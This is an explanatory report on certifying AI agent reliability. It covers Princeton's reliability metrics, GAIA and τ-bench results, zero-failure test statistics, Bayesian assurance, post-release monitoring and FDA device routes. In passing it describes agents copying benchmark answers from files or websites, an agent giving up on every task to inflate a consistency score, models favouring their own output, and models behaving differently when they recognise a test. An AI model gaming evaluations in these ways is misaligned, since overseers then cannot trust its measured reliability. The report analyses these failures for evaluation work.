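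| Brier-based score | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The flat agent has perfect calibration, but its ratings don't help anyone choose which cases to check. With the sharp agent, the firm could send every case below 50% to a clerk and automate the rest without error. Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier-based score as their overall score for predictability because it reflects both calibration and how well the ratings separate successes from failures. It is 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For the flat agent, that is 1 − (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.79.

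The Brier-based score also depends on accuracy, even though the framework is meant to separate reliability from capability. If an agent reports 100% confidence on every task, its calibration and Brier-based scores both equal its accuracy. When that accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, the agent's predictability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, even though it is no better at flagging its failures.

### Safety

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly, for how often an agent breaks the rules of its job and how much harm results. Compliance is the share of tasks with no violation. When a task does include a violation, the worst one gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. The combined score is:

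safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity in those tasks)

An agent that breaks a rule on 2% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 1 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity (1) on 1% of tasks gets the same high score. At a desk that handles 10,000 cases a month, the first agent might issue 200 moderately wrong refunds, while the second might expose 100 customers' private data.

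Averaging safety with the other dimensions would hide the problem almost completely. If an agent scored 0.80 on each of the other three, its average would be 0.8475 with a safety score of 0.99 and 0.85 with perfect safety. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of the overall reliability score and treat any decline in it as a breach of a hard constraint. A firm would do well to also set a separate limit for high-severity violations, since the safety score alone does not distinguish these two agents.

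### Combining the scores

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. It makes a poor gate for deployment because agents with very different accuracy can get the same score. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, an agent with 25.7% accuracy and one with 76.2% both have an overall score of 0.82. The agent with the lowest accuracy, 12.9%, ties for the best outcome consistency, at 0.84, because it fails so regularly.

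Agents with the same accuracy and overall score can also have different weaknesses. Two agents on the GAIA page are right about a third of the time and score 0.72 overall. When tools fail, the first loses 38% of its accuracy and the second loses none. But the second is much worse at judging its own work, with a predictability of 0.61 against 0.78. A firm with unreliable software and plenty of reviewers should prefer the second agent, while a firm with stable software and no reviewers might want neither.

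Separate minimums for accuracy and for each relevant metric would avoid these ties and make the gate harder to game. Without an accuracy minimum, a developer whose agent succeeds on a task three times in five could raise the agent's consistency on that task from 0.04 to 1 by making it give up every time.

### The experiment

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models (14 in the preprint) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 tasks require an agent to answer questions by browsing the web, reading files and running code. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state.

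The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Such errors distort predictability scores as well as accuracy, because an agent that solves a task correctly and with confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.8% accuracy and 0.56 predictability on the full set, compared with 71.8% and 0.78 on the verified tasks.

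The team found that agents taking GAIA could open a file containing the right answer, recognise the benchmark from a folder name, or find the answers on public websites. It blocked all three for the final version. Anyone who runs a deployment gate needs similar checks, because an agent that copies the answers will score as both accurate and consistent.

The team ran each model on every task five times. They set the temperature to zero for models that allowed it, which removes deliberate randomness from word choice. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences and server load. To test prompt robustness, the team had GPT-4o, an older model, rewrite each instruction five times with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They also used GPT-4o to judge whether agents had broken any rules, and how seriously.

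To test fault robustness, the test software introduced faults into 20% of tool calls. In the code outline that Rabanser and colleagues published, the software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. About 10.5% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) survive all three attempts, so an agent would see only about 2% of its calls fail. An agent that makes ten calls per task would see a failure on about one task in five.

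### What improved and what barely did

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose rapidly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where Princeton researchers found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors.

The comparison of overall trends is weaker evidence than it looks. Across both benchmarks, average accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. An agent that fails five tasks out of six still scores 0.69 for reliability, so reliability has much less room to improve than accuracy. The individual metrics are more informative. Two of Google's Flash models, released in April 2025 and May 2026, illustrate the pattern on GAIA.

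| GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46.7% | 79.2% |
| Calibration | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Discrimination | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Consistency in the order of steps | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Overall reliability | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but some of that gain may have come from accuracy rising towards the models' already high confidence. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash has an accuracy of 79.2%, a calibration of 0.79 and a Brier-based score of 0.80. On τ-bench, the figures are 80.8%, 0.81 and 0.82. An agent that claimed near-certainty every time would get almost the same scores. Rabanser and colleagues also describe every agent as severely overconfident on τ-bench, with modest improvement only in newer Claude models. On GAIA, however, the agent with the highest overall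 score is right 68.5% of the time and has a calibration of 0.97, which it could not have reached by always claiming near-certainty.

Compliance on τ-bench also rose, from 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.97 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most violations were of low or medium severity, and the most common was a wrong charge or refund. Gemini 3.5 Flash still broke a rule on about 3% of tasks, which would be a serious problem for a system that handles refunds unsupervised.

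Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination on GAIA barely improved and got worse in some recent models. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a success higher confidence than a failure in only 57% of pairs. A firm that upgraded from the older Flash model would have far fewer errors but would find the remaining ones harder to identify. On τ-bench, discrimination generally improved, but not by much. The researchers also tried accepting only the answers in which each model had the most confidence. For most models, this worked no better than accepting answers at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed even modest ability to pick the right ones.

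Consistency also remained low. GPT-5.5 has an outcome consistency of 0.60 on GAIA. With five runs, a task with both successes and failures scores either 0.36 or 0.04, so an average of 0.60 means that GPT-5.5 had mixed results on between 42% and 63% of the tasks. Even the best score on GAIA, 0.84, implies mixed results on at least a sixth of them. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task.

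Most models handled faults and format changes well, though the result on faults is less impressive because they encountered so few. Rewording caused more problems, especially on GAIA. An airline agent has only a few sensible actions to choose from, so a small misreading does limited damage, whereas on the open web it can lead an agent to run a completely different search.

### What the study leaves open

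The clearest reason not to generalise from these scores is that they differ so much between the two benchmarks. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench. Neither score measures how the model would handle another company's refunds. In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan advise firms to build their own tests around their own data and setting.

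Rabanser and colleagues tried only one software framework, or scaffold, on each benchmark, and a different one could change the results. A language model judged the violations, so its mistakes affect the safety scores. Setting the temperature to zero may have made agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy. The agents rated their own confidence, because customers usually can't inspect the internal workings of the leading models. A separate monitoring model, or a predictor trained on past failures, might flag errors better. The 26 airline tasks are far too few to show that failures are rare.

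The metrics also don't measure whether the agent's reasoning was sound, although Pan and colleagues count unsound reasoning as a failure. An agent that repeated its bad reasoning on every run would get a perfect score on the Princeton trajectory metrics, as long as it took the same actions.

### Capability rankings and performance in use

The study predates the flagship models of autumn 2026, and nobody has published a full set of these metrics for them. But other tests show whether a high capability ranking predicts good performance at particular jobs.

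Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering, Fable leads Astra by 167 to 164.

Epoch also tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found in October that these two models led with an average of 65% each. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the successors to both. GPT-6.2 Astra matched its predecessor's 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the capabilities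 index. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

This is one small employer's work, and the grades measure quality, not repeatability. But the 17-point gap is strong evidence against using a capability index to decide which models pass a gate, because the index barely reflected it. Hong also found that models tended to rely on their first attempts and to prefer their own output to better work by people. A firm that let such a model approve its own work would have a weak check on errors.

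*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in which a model can decline to answer. The main score runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts wrong answers from right ones. A separate "hallucination rate" measures how often, when a model doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer.

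In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Sol was only four points behind Astra on Epoch's index. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 67% of answers right and a main score of 43. Those figures imply that about 24% of its answers were wrong, so it answered wrongly instead of declining on nearly three quarters of the questions it didn't get right. The model with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, is the tiny MiniCPM5-1B. A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%.

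Strict grading can also make a capable model look much less dependable. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion experts wrote for that task. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported pass rates of 33.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 28.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26.2% for Claude Fable 5.1. The test has 1,275 criteria across 100 documents, or about 13 per document. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all 13 only about a third of the time. Which figure better describes its reliability depends on whether a client can use a document with one mistake in it.

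### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

A model that never failed would be perfectly consistent and could justifiably report 100% confidence every time. Separate reliability tests might therefore become unnecessary if models keep improving. The Princeton results give this objection some support, because the six agents with the highest overall reliability are also the six most accurate. Part of that link arises because the Brier-based score tends to rise as an overconfident agent becomes more accurate.

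Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds for a perfect model but think it matters little in practice while agents fail on a fifth or more of realistic tasks. In their post, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that unpredictable failures would stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work only if agents succeeded at least 99.9% of the time, the level their group expects critical infrastructure to need. An agent that handled 100,000 refunds a year with a 99% success rate would get 1,000 of them wrong, and if those errors were scattered at random, a clerk would have to check every refund to find them.

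They doubted that language-model agents were on course for that level. They noted that a straight-line projection would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years, but expected each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before. Little data supports either projection. Agents with narrow jobs could reach that level much sooner than agents that have to handle anything on the web.

Accuracy misses some failures, however fast it rises. τ-bench counts a task as a success if the database ends up in the right state, so an agent could score 100% while skipping every identity check. It could also score 100% on one wording of each request and fail when customers phrase things differently. Higher accuracy could therefore make the tests of consistency and predictability unnecessary, but not the tests of compliance and robustness. Even then, the accuracy would have to be measured on the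 job itself. If an index ranks two models as equals when one does much better work, a firm can't use it to decide which model to trust with its refunds.

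## How much evidence a reliability certificate needs

A firm that wants to certify its AI refund agent has to decide how many cases to test and how many failures to allow. The arithmetic is simple if each case is an independent draw from real use, the grader is always right and the system never changes. None of these conditions holds reliably for such agents, and when one fails, the firm has to run more tests or make a weaker claim.

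### The zero-failure test

Suppose an agent fails each case with probability *p*. Its chance of getting through *n* independent cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)^n. If the firm wants an agent this bad to have at most a 5% chance of passing, it needs (1 − *p*)^n ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms, and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative, gives:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call it the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the formula to safety tests of language models and gets the figures in the zero-failure column below. The other columns follow from the binomial distribution.

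| Reliability to show | Trials with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | about 6,300 |
| 99.999% | 299,572 | about 474,000 | about 630,000 |

Demonstrating reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, the Princeton group's range for critical infrastructure, therefore takes about 3,000 to 300,000 trials without a failure. Checking 300,000 results at five minutes each would take one person about 14 years of full-time work.

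*CORE-RL* (2026) has a similar table for a simulated robot, with a looser target of a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence. Certifying the robot takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. With 50 failures it takes 1,202 trials, an observed failure rate of 4.2%. A long enough test can therefore certify a system that fails regularly, if its failure rate is slightly below the limit.

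The tester has to fix the number of allowed failures in advance. Suppose a firm plans on 299 clean trials, sees one failure and extends the test to 473 trials. An agent that fails 1% of the time can now pass with no failures in 299 trials or one in 473, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses statistical bounds that stay valid however often the tester looks at the results, but they require a small multiple of the number of runs.

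The 95% is the test's chance of catching a bad agent. The probability that a certified agent is good also depends on how many of the submitted agents are bad and whether vendors can resubmit them. A vendor who submits the same bad agent 14 times has a better than even chance of getting it certified at least once.

The zero-failure test can also reject good agents. An agent that fails once in 10,000 cases, ten times better than a limit of 1 in 1,000, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. Allowing one failure but requiring 4,742 trials cuts its chance of rejection to 8%. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents after changes, adds an "inconclusive" verdict for results that support neither a pass nor a fail. In its example, an agent needs an 85% pass rate, but after 50 trials the data are still consistent with a rate as low as 78.9%. An inconclusive verdict has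 to block deployment, or vendors will have a reason to run short tests.

### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

Ordinary safety benchmarks are far too small to detect failure rates as low as one in a billion. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of passing all 520.

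In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so the expected wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. Few makers could afford to test more than ten copies.

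The requirement itself isn't excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of suffering one over 30 years. They also worked out how little a clean record predicts. For an observer with no prior beliefs, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has this chance of running for another *t*:

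t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand clean hours therefore give only an even chance of a thousand more.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't close the gap, because the faults that cause failures most often show up first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, testers had to run the software nearly 12 times as long to make the average time between failures 3.7 times as long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated another program's debugging record to the one-in-a-billion target and found that the last fault alone would take 340,000 years to appear.

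Very low failure rates are slightly easier to demonstrate for AI agents than for flight computers, because agents are easier to copy. Butler and Finelli accept that testers could demonstrate such rates for a system that acts rarely but runs quickly. A system that handles one input a day, in a tenth of a second, would take about 1.3 years to test. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* estimates that demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion per run takes about three billion runs without a failure. If an agent took a minute per run, 10,000 copies could finish in seven months. The firm would also need three billion realistic cases and a correct verdict on each, which is probably the greater obstacle.

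Multiplying an agent's error rate by the share of errors that a second model misses gives the pair's combined error rate only if the two fail independently. If they do, an agent that errs once in 1,000 cases and a checker that misses one error in 1,000 would together let through one error in a million cases. Littlewood and Strigini found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. When failure rates are too low to verify by testing, aviation regulators rely partly on examining how a manufacturer develops its software.

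### How far prior evidence helps

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it, from earlier products or from its design. Bayesian inference starts with these beliefs, called a prior, and updates them as results come in. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and an assessor who has to invent one can easily build in optimism that the evidence doesn't support.

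Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to specify much less. They might state only that they are 80% confident the agent fails at most once in 10,000 cases. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that the method then uses whichever prior consistent with this statement gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

For a clean test, that worst prior is easy to find. It puts the 80% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the highest rate the belief allows. It puts the other 20% just above the limit that the firm wants to rule out, where a bad agent is likeliest to survive the test. If θ is the assessor's initial confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and *p* is the limit, then:

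confidence after n clean trials = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The table shows how many clean trials it takes to become 95% confident that the failure rate is no more than 1 in 1,000.

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

A strong prior can remove the need for most of the testing, but the assessor in the last row already believed the claim before testing began. Extremely low failure rates still take a very large number of trials to demonstrate, even with a strong prior. With a limit of one in a billion, an assessor who starts out 90% confident in a rate ten times lower still needs about 830 million trials without a failure.

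A developer's record is weak support for the initial confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded on all *n* previous projects, an observer with no other information should put its chance of success on the next at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, adds that expensive analyses claiming very improbable accidents are often wrong.

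*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests that a better source of evidence is a separate safety system simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. At the refund desk, this could be a few lines of code that block any payment above $50. Engineers can check those lines far more thoroughly than a language model. The firm could then claim with high confidence that no refund exceeds $50, though with much less confidence that every refund is correct.

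Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, uses a version of the method to derive a more practical measure, the worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure. For a refund desk, that could be the chance of handling the next 1,000 cases without an error.

### Trials that aren't independent

Test writers often produce many cases from one template, changing only the names and amounts. If the agent handles one of these correctly, it will probably handle the others too, so each extra case adds little. Kaur uses a standard correction:

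effective trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here *m* is the number of cases per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 cases per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 2,995 cases provide about as much evidence as 880 independent ones. The firm would need about 10,200 cases to match the evidence from 2,995 independent ones. Kaur treats the formula as a rough guide and recommends statistical models designed for clustered data. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) takes a conservative Bayesian approach to the same problem.

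Counting repeated runs of a task as independent trials can be just as misleading. The Princeton researchers ran each of their 26 airline tasks five times. If an agent succeeded every time, counting the runs as 130 independent trials would rule out failure rates above 2.3%, while counting them as 26 trials would rule out only rates above 10.9%. Repeated runs show how consistent the agent is on those tasks but provide little evidence about how it would perform on others.

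The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 shows how much the unit matters. It reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response the judge considered too harmful, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and Kaur notes that the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among those 1,640. Users would care about the rate per response, because responses are what they receive.

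The answer a certificate covers may differ from the one a customer gets. The scheme in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* certifies the answer an agent gives most often when asked the same question repeatedly. A refund desk that runs the agent only once per case couldn't rely on the certified reliability figure.

A clean test record can support very different claims about a multi-stage task, depending on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, where a clean record means that the agent never succeeds. Suppose testers start the agent ten times at each of four stages and it never gets past any of them. They want 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing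 the whole task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports that claim for a campaign of 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports it for only 10 attempts, because the agent no longer needs four successes in a row.

### Test cases that don't match real use

Suppose the refund agent fails on 2% of foreign-currency purchases and never fails on anything else. Foreign-currency purchases make up 1% of the test cases but 20% of the firm's real ones. The agent therefore fails 1 in 5,000 test cases on average, which gives it a 55% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without an error. In use it fails 1 in 250 cases, four times the limit that the trials were meant to check.

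Kaur measured a gap between safety tests and real use. She compared two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from genuine attacks. Without an argument connecting the tests to real use, a clean test result puts no upper bound on the failure rate in use.

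*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes describing the operating envelope as a probability distribution, with a share for each kind of case, and drawing the tests from it. The refund desk could take the shares from last year's records, but those records would not cover kinds of case that are new this year, or customers who change their behaviour once they learn that software approves refunds.

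Keeping test data secret also matters, because developers can train on public tests. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the US standards agency will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Such data could help check a vendor's general claims, though it wouldn't reproduce one firm's mix of customers.

### A grader that makes mistakes

The formula assumes someone notices every failure. If the grader catches only 80% of them, an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 appears to fail once in 1,250 cases, and the firm needs 3,744 trials without a detected failure instead of 2,995. That correction works only if the firm knows the catch rate and the misses are random. A language model that grades an agent built on the same model may miss exactly the mistakes the agent tends to make, and running more trials won't correct for that.

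False alarms have the opposite effect. If the grader wrongly flags one good result in 1,000, even a perfect agent has only a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a flag. People can recheck every flagged case, since there will be few of them. To estimate the misses, they also have to check a random sample of the results that the grader passed. If the grader is a language model, as it was for Rabanser and colleagues, people need to measure its error rates before they rely on a result of zero failures.

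### When the evidence expires

If the firm rewrites the refund agent's prompt after 2,995 clean trials, those trials are evidence about an agent it no longer uses. Littlewood and Strigini point out that repairs raise the same problem, because a fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault might be than the one it replaced. They see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards.

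Engineers have some idea of which parts of conventional software a change can affect, but a new language model can change every answer. A firm that upgraded Google's Flash model and retested only accuracy would have missed the drop in discrimination on GAIA.

Changes outside the model, such as an updated document store or a renamed database field, can void evidence just as a new model can. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents it as current, and a technician then follows it. The system has failed, even though each part seems to work on its own. For systems that modify themselves, Pan and colleagues would treat every retained change as a repair that needs a version number and independent tests.

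Old evidence may still count if the assessor can argue that the new situation is no harder. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a driverless-vehicle example that uses conservative Bayesian inference. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, the assessor's confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it only to about 89.9%, and the gain levels off because the assessor isn't certain that the old setting is a fair guide to the new one. A firm could use this reasoning for a small prompt change, but it would be hard to justify for a new model.

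### Monitoring after release

Cases from real use avoid the problem of unrepresentative tests, because they come from the right distribution. If an AI system that handles refunds processes 10,000 cases in its first month and a reliable check of all of them finds no failures, its operator can rule out failure rates above about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. Only checked cases count, so a clerk who audits 500 random cases a month needs six months to collect the 2,995 failure-free cases required to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000. Complaints can't replace these audits, because few customers report a refund that is too large.

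The firm can limit the damage in the meantime by expanding in steps. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which clean operation at each stage supports a cautious prediction about the next. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior beliefs who has seen 3,000 clean cases can be 95% confident that the next 158 will be clean, but no more than that. At that rate, it would take 45 stages for the total number of cases to grow tenfold. The chance of getting through all of them without a failure is only 10%, so the firm should expect to stop at some point, and expanding in steps lets it stop early.

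Pan and colleagues recommend monitoring an agent's inputs, for signs that customers are asking for different things, and its outputs, such as how often staff override it. The analysis has to allow for failures that bunch together. Waymo's disengagement rate in the Californian driving records appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but once Pan and colleagues allowed for bunching, the data were also consistent with no improvement. They found no public collection of AI agents' field failures that also records how much the agents were used, so for now each firm has to rely on its own logs.

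### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Counting failures discards useful information, because a test records a refusal of a dangerous request as a success whether the chance of a harmful answer was one in a hundred or one in a trillion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate that chance for each query, either by sampling many answers or by reading probabilities directly from the model. They then use the ten riskiest queries to forecast how risky the worst query in a much larger set will be.

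The forecast relies on an observed pattern. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the riskiest query's probability of producing the behaviour shrinks towards zero by about the same factor. Suppose this probability is e⁻¹² (about 6 in a million) for the riskiest query in 100, and e⁻⁹ (about 1 in 8,000) for the riskiest in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it keeps doing so, the riskiest query in 10,000 will produce the behaviour about once in 850 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 160.

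Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. They tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries and assumed the larger set came from the same distribution as the smaller one. Across their tests of forecasting the worst query's risk, the method underestimated it about a third of the time.

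Later work reduces the number of samples needed to estimate the individual probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. To avoid taking so many samples, they altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then corrected for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a customer who rents a closed model can't use it.

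*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model behaves in rare ways, using only prompts and answers. To estimate how often a model writes extremely long answers, for example, a program could keep the prompts that produced the longest 10%, create variations on them, and repeat the selection. Four such rounds reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The method produced estimates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and needed as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use. They also note that OpenAI's simulation of deployment, which uses more realistic conversations, loses precision when events are rare enough.

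A skilled attack can provide more evidence about a model's safety than thousands of routine prompts. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign, a deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave, that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts when testers are trying to distinguish a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts from one that fails once in 2,000. The campaign's success rates are hypothetical, and a tester would have to measure them, starting with a model known to have the flaw. Even then, the measured rates may not apply to a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

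All these methods test for behaviours that someone has already defined, and they mostly give estimates without the guarantee of a zero-failure test. An alarming forecast is a good reason to refuse a certificate, but a reassuring one is weaker support for granting it, because the forecast has the least data on the rarest failures.

### The evidence file

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier AI developers and found only one harm rate reported with both the exact number of failures and the exact number of trials. None gave the information needed to correct for related test cases. Her reporting template covers the statistics, while Pan and colleagues' outline of a reliability case covers the engineering. Together with the requirements above, they suggest that the refund agent's file should contain:

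- the exact configuration, including the model version, prompt, tools, permissions, spending limits and document store, and the person responsible for it
- the agent's job, the customers and cases that the claim covers, and the cases that the agent must pass to a clerk
- the definition of a failure, with levels of severity and separate limits for the worst kinds, such as paying the wrong person
- the claim itself, for example "fewer than 1 wrong refund in 1,000 cases, at 95% confidence"
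- the test plan, dated before the test began, with the number of trials, the failures allowed, the stopping rule and any earlier attempts at certification
- the source of the test cases, a comparison with the firm's real mix of cases, and a list of who had seen them
- the raw counts of trials and failures, the number of runs per case, and the upper limit on the failure rate with and without a correction for related cases
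- the grader's rates of missed failures and false alarms, measured against people's judgements
- any prior belief that reduced the amount of testing, with the evidence for it
- forecasts of rare failures and the results of red-team campaigns, including how often the same campaign succeeds against a model with a known flaw
- the monitoring plan, with the share of cases that staff will audit and the results that would suspend the agent
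- an expiry date and a list of changes that end the certificate early, with the tests that each one requires

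## How medical regulators approve AI for a stated use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks makers of medical AI for much of what the refund agent's file contains. A maker states what the product is for, shows that it does that job, and can get some later changes approved in advance. By about September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to MedTech Dive.

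### One device's route to market

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, checks for this damage in an ordinary doctor's office. Staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either seeing a specialist or repeating the test in 12 months. In April 2018 it became the first device the FDA authorised to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the images.

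IDx-DR is intended only to detect "more than mild" retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy before, using images from one camera, the Topcon NW400. A clinic that used it on children, or to look for glaucoma, could not rely on the FDA's review.

The intended use also helps determine the risk class. Class I covers low-risk products such as tongue depressors, class II covers moderate-risk products, and class III covers products such as pacemakers, whose failure could kill. The route to market depends mainly on the class and on whether a similar device is already on sale.

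| Route | When a maker uses it | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device, the "predicate", is already on the market | The new device has the same intended use, and its technical differences raise no new kinds of safety question |
| De Novo | The device is new but its risk is low or moderate | General rules, plus any special ones for this type of device, can control the risks |
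| Premarket approval | The risk is high | The device's own evidence, usually from clinical trials, gives reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |

IDx-DR had no predicate device, so its maker took the De Novo route. The FDA put it in class II and wrote special controls for all software of the same type. These controls require makers to supply clinical performance data, train users, and have a protocol for judging which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

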